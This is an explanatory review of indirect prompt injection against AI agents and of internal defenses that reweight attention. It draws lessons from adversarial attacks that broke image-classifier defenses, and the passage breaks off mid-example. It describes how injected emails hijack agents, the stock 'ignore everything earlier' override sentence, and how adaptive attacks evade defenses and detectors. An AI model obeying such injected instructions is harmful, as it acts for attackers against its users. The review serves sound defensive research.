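# Testing agent defenses that change a model's internal processing against attackers who know the defense

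## How agents are hijacked and what it means to defend them from the inside

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as an email client, a browser or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks for a user. Strangers write much of what an agent reads while it works. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text so that the agent acts for the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The security foundation OWASP listed prompt injection as the top threat to AI agents from 2023 to 2026, as Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-SecAlign*.

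Most defenses check incoming text, retrain the model or restrict what the agent may do. A newer type, the internal-modulation defense, alters the model's attention, hidden states or layers while it runs, so that an instruction in an email carries less weight than the same words from the user. Developers of these defenses report low rates of successful attack, but the rates may rise when the attacker knows how the defense works.

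### One email, step by step

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) illustrates the attack with a real sample from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants tried to hijack an email assistant. A user asks for a summary of some emails. The model can't see the inbox, so it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here, one that reads emails) and its arguments. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the accumulated text that the model reads before it writes. One email in that result contains an instruction from the attacker. The model reads it along with the rest and, instead of the summary, writes a second tool call that sends an email the attacker wanted. The software runs that call too, because it has the same form as a call the user wanted.

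An agent typically alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool results until it returns a final answer. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trust the user, the model and the software that runs the tools, but nothing that the tools return, since anybody may have written a hotel review or an email. The attacker therefore only needs to get text in front of the agent, and sending an email is one of the easiest ways to do that. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that carried hidden instructions and were meant to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

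A model can follow an attacker's instructions because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out. The software adds special markers to show which text comes from the system's designer, which from the user and which from a tool, and a well-written library stops an email from forging them. But the model receives these markers as more input, which training has taught it to give some weight, and an attacker can still write something that merely looks like a user's message.

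The email case is a tool hijack, in which the agent calls a tool the user did not ask for. Parameter manipulation is less conspicuous. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent sends the payment to the attacker's account. In delegated authority, the user's own request tells the agent to follow instructions found in the content. Obeying those instructions is arguably correct, so Russinovich leaves such cases out of scope. Real requests often come close to this. One task in the AgentDojo benchmark tells the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment accordingly. An agent that ignored everything in the file would be safe but couldn't do the task.

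### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 100,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model writes a tool call the same way it writes a sentence of a summary, one token at a time.

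Inside the model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another (GPT-3 has 96 layers). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this continually updated vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, and that result stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. The vectors at any given point are the model's hidden states, also called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

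Each layer has two parts. One is a small network that handles every token separately. The other is attention, which moves information between tokens, and it is through attention that words in an email can influence what the model writes further down. Attention happens in many heads that run in parallel. For the token at the end of the sequence, one head computes

softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

following the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave in *Attention Is All You Need*. Here q is the query, a vector of d numbers that the head computes from the current token's residual stream. K is a matrix with one row per token in the context, and each row is that token's key, also d numbers long. The small T means transposed, so qKᵀ multiplies the query with every key and gives one score per token. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax raises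 e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. V holds a third vector for each token, its value, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights.

Suppose, as a toy example, that an attention head scores three tokens. After the division by √d, a token from the user's request scores 2, a token from the injected instruction scores 2 and a filler word scores 0. The softmax gives them about 47%, 47% and 6% of the head's attention. If a defense subtracts 3 from the injected token's score, the shares become about 84%, 4% and 11%. The model can still read the whole email, but this head now draws mostly on the user's request.

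In a real model, instruction-following is distributed across many heads and layers, as Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Heads of Security*. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in all. A defender therefore has no single component to turn off, and an attacker may have other routes when one is blocked.

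### Where a defense can act

In the email assistant example, an input filter is a second program between the inbox and the model that drops or flags any email that looks like an injection. If the filter misses one, the model receives it with no protection. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights (the numbers set by training) so that it tends to ignore instructions in tool results. Limits on tools leave the model unchanged and block the action instead. If the user asked for a summary, for example, the software refuses to send mail. These limits do not depend on recognizing the injection, but someone has to specify what the agent was supposed to do, which is hard when the user's request is vague.

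An internal-modulation defense leaves the email and the available tools unchanged but alters how the model processes the email. The defense might lower the attention scores of all tokens in the tool result, as in the toy case, or push their residual-stream vectors away from the region where the user's instructions usually lie. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out customers who only rent a model through an interface. The operator also needs to know which tokens came from a tool, but the serving software usually tracks that already.

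The distinction between internal defenses and fine-tuning is blurry because some internal defenses have trained parts. Shilov and colleagues train 46,080 parameters to control attention in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for the fine-tuned defense they test against. Researchers also disagree on labels. Ma and colleagues classify that fine-tuned defense as "system-level", along with limits on tools, while its developers call it "model-level".

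SecAlign is the defense that others are usually compared with. To build its training prompts, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) take an ordinary set of training instructions and paste one example's instruction into another example's data. They pair each prompt with a desirable answer, which responds to the original instruction, and an undesirable one, which responds to the pasted instruction. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to make the desirable answer more likely relative to the undesirable one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. *SecAlign* reported that hand-written attacks never succeeded and that computer-optimized attacks had success rates mostly under 10%.

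The original SecAlign recipe made agents worse at their tasks. It always put the injection at the end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. Chen and colleagues revised the recipe in *Meta-SecAlign*, moving about half of the injections to the beginning, and the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed when not under attack rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. Shilov and colleagues use this revised recipe, also known as SecAlign++, but call it "SecAlign", so comparing figures across papers requires checking which version each one tested.

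### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task towards utility under attack only if the agent completes it without side effects from the attack. If an assistant writes a perfect summary but also sends the attacker's email, that case lowers utility under attack and raises the ASR.

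Two benchmarks supply many of the published numbers. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and 32 steal data, which requires the agent to fetch the data and then send it. The test covers only part of a task. It assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives it a prepared response containing the injection, and records what it does next. In the base setting, the response contains only the attacker's instruction. The enhanced setting adds a fixed sentence before the instruction that tells the model to ignore everything earlier. An agent built on GPT-4 carried out the attack in 24% of the base cases and 47% of the enhanced ones.

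Those percentages leave out cases in which the agent's output was unusable. Zhan and colleagues call this rate ASR-valid, and the rate over all outputs ASR-all. The two differ widely when a model often produces unusable output. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are usable and 100 attacks succeed, ASR-valid is 20% and ASR-all is 10%.

AgentDojo tests agents in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) whose contents change as the agent acts. It pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal there, so the workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 cases. At launch, the four environments together had 97 tasks and 629 cases. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, short programs inspect the environment to check, for example,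 whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had hijacked them. A low ASR can therefore result from a model's incompetence, so it means little without the utility figures.

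### What an attacker can do with a gradient

Much of the thinking about attackers who know the defense comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a case simple enough to work through by hand, a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between 3 and 7 based on whether the total is above or below a threshold.

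The gradient is a list with one number per pixel, showing how fast and in which direction the model's error changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the model's weighted sum of the pixels shifts by ε × m × n. For a digit image with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 would give a shift of 19.6, although each pixel would contribute only a small part of it. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues used this ε and raised a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on digits that people can still read.

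Text is harder to attack with gradients than images are, because an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can adjust a pixel's brightness. They have to swap it for a different token, and the gradient gives only a hint about which swap might help. With 25 free positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹²⁵ possible strings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

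A static attack, such as InjecAgent's enhanced prompt, is a fixed text written without reference to the defense under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimizes the attack against that particular defense. Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and the defense's details and can compute gradients through both. A black-box attack uses only the outputs of the defended system; Nasr and colleagues separate attackers who also see the model's probabilities from those who see only the finished text. Black-box attacks can be adaptive too. The attacker in AutoDojo does not know which defense is running, but improves the injection by watching which attempts succeed. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model or defense and then tries it on another.

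A defense that stops most fixed attacks can still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which marks off part of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Both work by changing the prompt, so a defense that edits the model's hidden states might fare differently.

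Shilov and colleagues ran InjecAgent's static attacks on three versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. One was undefended, one used SecAlign, and one used their own internal defense, learned attention gates. The attacks never succeeded against any version, so the static test did not distinguish the defended models from the undefended one. They then used reinforcement learning to train attacker models that had access only to outputs. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against SecAlign, and 10% against the gates.

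## What happened to image-classifier defenses

Image classifiers have the longest record of defenses that looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. In three studies published between 2017 and 2020, researchers examined 32 defenses and fully or partly defeated 30. Some of these defenses, and some that researchers broke separately, altered the classifier's internal processing, which makes them the closest precedents for internal-modulation defenses in agents.

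The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker alters them. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each color value by at most ε = 8/255, about 3% of its full range, a change people can hardly see. An ordinary classifier that labels 95% of these photographs correctly drops to about 0% under such an attack.

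### Three rounds of attacks

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is running and how its developers trained it, but has to train a substitute to develop attacks on. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. Six detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against zero-knowledge attackers. Against perfect-knowledge attackers, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

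One of the detectors, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh class for adversarial images. It had learned to recognize attacks on the original classifier, and it flagged 98.5% of those that Carlini and Wagner built. When they ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained classifier itself, the attack succeeded every time and needed to alter the images only about 10% more than before.

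A year later, developers routinely ran strong gradient attacks on their own defenses, and some defenses seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven defenses relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their claims held up.

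Developers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost none had done so in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers used well-known techniques to circumvent all thirteen recent defenses they examined, although nearly all of these had come with an adaptive evaluation. They contacted the developers of all thirteen, and the twelve groups that replied confirmed the results. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own.

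An adaptive test can miss a defense's weakness, as the one in "The Odds are Odd" did. The paper proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift, because adversarial images tend to be less stable than ordinary ones. It reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. It also tested an attack designed to withstand the noise, but this attack made the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, and the abnormal confidence made the attack detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attack image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to 0% when they made the match withstand the noise too.

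Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They therefore treat surviving earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defenses, as only a sanity check.

### How a useless gradient hides a weakness

The usual white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the single gradient step from the handwritten-digit example many times:

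x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

Here x is the image, L is the loss (which measures how wrong the classifier is), α is the step size, and clip cuts back any change larger than ε. Over tens or hundreds of steps, the small increases in loss usually add up to a wrong label.

Gradient masking occurs when a gradient-based attack fails because the gradients are uninformative, even though successful attacks exist. As a toy example, suppose a classifier rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before processing the image. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD makes no progress, but a change of 0.1 still reaches the classifier. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defense's design makes unavoidable, and they distinguish three forms.

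Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. A defense called thermometer encoding replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended classifier forward unchanged, but computed the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly instead of in steps. They call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Attacking with the approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 0%.

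Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize something at each run. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), uses the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

In this formula, f is the classifier, t is the random transformation, and t₁ to tₙ are n draws of it. One defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its developers dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over draws of the transformation and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

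Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds its own output back through a network many times, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. If each factor were 0.5, fifty repetitions would shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵. PixelDefend used a generative model to rebuild every image before classification, and its developers reported 46% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get around this long computation and reduced that accuracy to 9%. Their attack on Defense-GAN, a similar defense, succeeded only 45% of the time.

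### Random pruning and winner-take-all layers

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly switched off neurons while the network ran. Like many agent defenses, theirs worked on a finished model with no retraining. In each layer it makes r random draws, and neuron j comes up in any one draw with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|

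where hⱼ is the neuron's output, or activation. The defense sets neurons that never come up to zero. It divides each survivor by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, the neuron's chance of surviving, to keep the layer's average output the same. With four activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, for example, the strongest neuron survives 87% of the time and the weakest 34%. An attacker can't predict which neurons will be active.

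When the attacker could change each color value by up to 4 levels out of 255, PGD left the undefended network with 31.0% accuracy and the pruned one with 76.7%. But adversarial images built on the undefended network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defense therefore did better than one who attacked it directly, so the direct attack was weak. Dhillon and colleagues reported both figures and attributed the difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking a randomized network. They estimated each gradient from only ten draws.

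Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%, but they had attacked a faulty copy of the defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's reimplementation did not average the network's predictions over several runs. To keep the copy accurate on ordinary images, Carlini had to prune less than the original did, which weakened the defense. The attack failed against the correct version, even with over 10,000 steps. However, adversarial images made against the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time. This led Dhillon and Carlini to run the pruned network forward but compute gradients through the undefended one, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

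The k-winners-take-all defense relied entirely on gradient masking. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposes that each layer keep its k largest outputs and set the rest to zero. The strongest reported results came from keeping a tenth of each layer's outputs. A tiny change in the image can replace one neuron in the top k with another, which makes the prediction jump. The developers claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinary network and 50.0% for one also trained on adversarial examples. Attacks by Tramèr and colleagues reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, respectively.

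The original tests were weak. Their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. The developers also relied on transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they are unlikely to refute a claim of 50% robustness.

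When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient described only the stretch where it was measured. They averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted versions of the image, which revealed the overall slope. The defense had also undermined the adversarial training, because the attack that supplied the training images was too weak to find effective ones. As a result, the network never learned to resist a stronger attack.

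### Strengthening some neurons and weakening others

AmI, a detector for face-recognition systems, is perhaps the image-classifier defense most similar to one that increases a language model's attention to the user and reduces its attention to an email. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Tao, Ma and colleagues looked for neurons tied to features that people recognize, such as eyes and noses. They replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed a lot. Then they pasted one nose into many photographs and noted which neurons stayed about the same. Neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons. AmI uses a second version of the network that amplifies all such feature neurons and dampens other neurons that are unusually active. If the two versions identify the face as different people, AmI rejects the image.

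Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial images from seven existing kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary photographs. They specified no limits on the attacker and tested no attack designed to fool both versions of the network.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that AmI is not robust, even without an adaptive attack. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, built an image that the original network confidently assigned to that person, and checked whether the second version of the network agreed. If it disagreed, Carlini tried again. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore flagged none of the final images, although it flags some ordinary photographs.

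*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) disputed Carlini's result. AmI has a setting, β, that controls how strongly it amplifies neurons, and Carlini had used the published value of 60. With β at 5, AmI caught all the attack images that had beaten it. But those images had been selected to beat the old setting, and the researchers didn't attack the new one. They also didn't report how many ordinary photographs it would reject. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that when a defense changes, the adaptive attack has to be redone with knowledge of the new version.

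The same reply undermines the original claim. At the published setting, Ma and colleagues measured 19% detection on a test for which Tao and colleagues had reported 97%. They could match the published figures only by choosing a different β, from 8 to 19, for each kind of attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose β to suit it.

### Combining the intermediate layers

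Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) observed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that when an attack makes a classifier call a dog a car, the middle layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. So they attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the predictions, which forces an attacker to fool many layers at once. They also gave the network every image at four resolutions, with random noise and jitter.

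CrossMax combines the layers' scores in a way that stops one overconfident layer from deciding the outcome. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The released code uses the third-highest result for each class as that class's final score.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defense with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. As further evidence, when they altered an image to make the model assign it to a particular class, the changes looked like that class to a person. Robust classifiers often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were informative.

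In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the public code and found gradient masking using existing tests. The loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the randomness fixed. They also rebuilt the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find adversarial examples for the defended model doesn't prove that there are none.

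They then assembled a stronger attack in stages, measuring accuracy on 100 test images after each addition:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + building the images on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

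The copy without CrossMax averaged the layers' scores instead. Adversarial images built using that copy also worked against the real defense, so CrossMax had made the weaknesses harder to find without removing them. The human-looking changes were real but didn't imply robustness.

Fort discovered that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. In the corrected work, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and had a separate program test them against the original defense.

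### Warning signs

From their broken defenses, Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs that an attack has failed because of the gradients:

- A single large gradient step works better than many small ones. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the size of the change. An unlimited attacker could replace the whole picture, so success should reach 100%.
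- Random changes find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit on the change doesn't bring more successes.

Signs like these sometimes appeared in the developers' own results. Stochastic activation pruning did worse against images built on the undefended network than against the direct attack. One of the thirteen defenses from 2020 kept some accuracy on handwritten digits even when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn every digit into the same gray square.

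Some developers concluded that a defense's robustness was real if it showed none of the five signs on the list. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) identified Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise of a learned strength to a network's weights or layer outputs, and it shows none of the signs. In one experiment, they compared networks with and without the noise, both trained on adversarial examples. Under ordinary PGD, the noise raised robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network slightly weaker. They recommend adding such averaging to the list but warn that the longer list may still miss some cases.

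### What lasted

Adversarial training survived all of this. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner maximum is the worst change the attacker can find, and the outer minimum trains the network against it. Athalye and colleagues tested a version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues that kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they could not disprove its developers' claims.

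Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. When Dhillon and colleagues tried a simple form of it for comparison, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 89.8% to 75.0%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change left out of the training. Some newer defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for changes even smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

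Testing also became more standardized. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one searches at random without gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this variety, the fixed settings and automatic checks that the attacks have run long enough. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which criticizes testing at a single value of ε, public robustness rankings still usually rely on AutoAttack.

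AutoAttack exposes weak defenses with little effort, but a good score against it is only weak evidence of robustness. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and it succeeded only partially on two of them. It also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject attacks. It overstated the robust accuracy of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" on CIFAR-100 by more than 30 percentage points.

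### Where the comparison with text is weak

The history of image-classifier defenses shows how testing goes wrong, and Nasr and colleagues found similar failures in language-model defenses in 2025. That history is less useful for predicting whether a particular agent defense will fail, because attacks on text work under different conditions.

BPDA and averaging can restore a useful gradient through a defense, but on text even a good gradient is only a rough guide to which tokens to swap. An attack may therefore fail because of gradient masking, the difficulty of searching through text, or real robustness. When black-box attacks beat white-box ones, that is also much weaker evidence of masking on text, since a black-box search may win even when the defense masks nothing.

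Text also has no natural counterpart to ε. A small ε ensures that a dog still looks like a dog, so testers can agree on what counts as a fair attack and compare defenses at the same limit. An injected email may contain any words at almost any length. Testers can limit its length or the number of attempts, but this restricts the attacker's resources without keeping the text's meaning fixed. Even an attacker with no such limits can fail, because an email is only part of the agent's input, whereas someone who can change every pixel controls the classifier's entire input. If a defense made the agent ignore all instructions in emails, no email would hijack it, regardless of length.

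Automated attacks are also slower on large language models. Zhang and colleagues used up to 40,000 gradient computations on one small image, with up to 400 steps and up to 100 gradients per step. The same number on a language model with 70 billion parameters would take far more computation, so testers are likely to stop earlier.

Defenders of agents have two advantages over defenders of image classifiers. An agent's attacker usually needs a particular action, such as a payment to a particular account, while an image attacker can often succeed with any wrong label. The agent's defender can also tell which tokens came from outside, whereas an image attacker's changes are mixed into the same pixels as the picture.

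## Defenses that reweight attention

Some defenses lower the attention scores of tokens that came from a tool. Researchers first developed this kind of control to make models follow instructions better, without considering attackers.

### Steering a model toward its instructions

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the highlighted part by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. To select the heads, the researchers steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task. LLaMA-7B did best with 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads steered, and worse with all of them steered. Its average score rose from 67% to 95%, or to 86% when the researchers selected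 heads without using the tested task.

InstABoost is a simpler method that adds a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, in all heads and layers (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, 2025). The softmax raises e to the power of each score, so adding B multiplies a token's weight by e^B before the weights are rescaled. PASTA can be written the same way, because multiplying a weight by 0.01 is equivalent to adding ln 0.01 (about −4.6) to the score.

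Guardieiro and colleagues also worked out how much this hinders text that competes with the instruction. They used a simplified model of a transformer in which instructions and other text supply rules that compete for attention. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, boosting multiplies the strength that the competing text needs by roughly

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

This factor is at most e^B, which is about 12 when B = 2.5. At that value of B, the factor is 6.6 for one instruction rule against one competing rule, but only 2.1 for one against nine. In a small trained model, adversarial text had to be repeated more times to work when B was larger, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the model will neglect information it needs for the task if B is too large. Defenses against injections face the same trade-off.

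*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied how prompt injection changes attention from the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts to write its answer. In certain attention heads, this token attended mostly to the original instruction when there was no attack and shifted to the injected instruction when there was one. The researchers call this the distraction effect, and attacks with higher success rates produced a larger shift.

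To find these heads, Attention Tracker used 30 random sentences and a copy of each with a simple injection added at the end. A head qualified if its average attention to the instruction without the injection, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average with the injection, plus four standard deviations. About 0.3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B passed, or roughly three. Attention Tracker averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction and raises an alarm if this "focus score" is too low.

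Hung and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on five small models and two sets of single prompts, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The tracker did worse against stronger attacks. In an appendix to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with emails designed to make the model send out private data. One attack, Beam Search, adds random-looking tokens to the injection, while another, Actor Critic, repeatedly rewrites the injection in ordinary language, guided by the model's output probabilities. At a threshold with a 1.4% false alarm rate, the tracker caught 66% of the Beam Search attacks and none of the Actor Critic attacks, although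 the best Actor Critic text hijacked the undefended model 76% of the time. A looser threshold raised detection to 87% and 69%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 10%. ShieldGemma, a separate classifier that reads only the text, caught 91% and 82% with no false alarms.

Shi and colleagues generated these attacks against the model without the tracker. An attacker who also optimized against the focus score might do even better.

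### How Heads of Security works

Heads of Security, which Shilov and colleagues published in October 2026, presents an always-on defense, which applies to all untrusted text without using a detector to decide whether an attack is present. Its attention gates are learned factors that scale how much each head attends to a given class of text.

The software first gives every token one of three labels. System prompts, user messages and the model's own output are trusted, tool results are untrusted, and the markers that separate messages are template tokens. The operator sets the boundaries between these labels. In a web-browsing test, for example, Shilov and colleagues labeled a site's interface as trusted and all content written by its users as untrusted.

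Each attention head has a table of nine gates, one for each combination of the reading token's label and the label of the token it reads. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so the gates have 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 parameters. The full table matters because an injection can reach the agent's output indirectly. A template token after an email might absorb the injected instruction, and the agent's next token might then read that template token. Training can also restrict this route, because the table includes a gate for template tokens that read untrusted text.

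The gates enter the attention formula as an extra term:

softmax(qKᵀ/√d + log σ(g))V

Here g is the table entry for each pair of labels, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) converts the entry to a gate between 0 and 1. Since e^(log σ(g)) = σ(g), the extra term multiplies each token's weight by its gate before the softmax rescales the weights.

Suppose a head splits its attention between the user's request (0.45), an injected instruction (0.45) and template tokens (0.10), and its gates are 1, 0.1 and 0.9:

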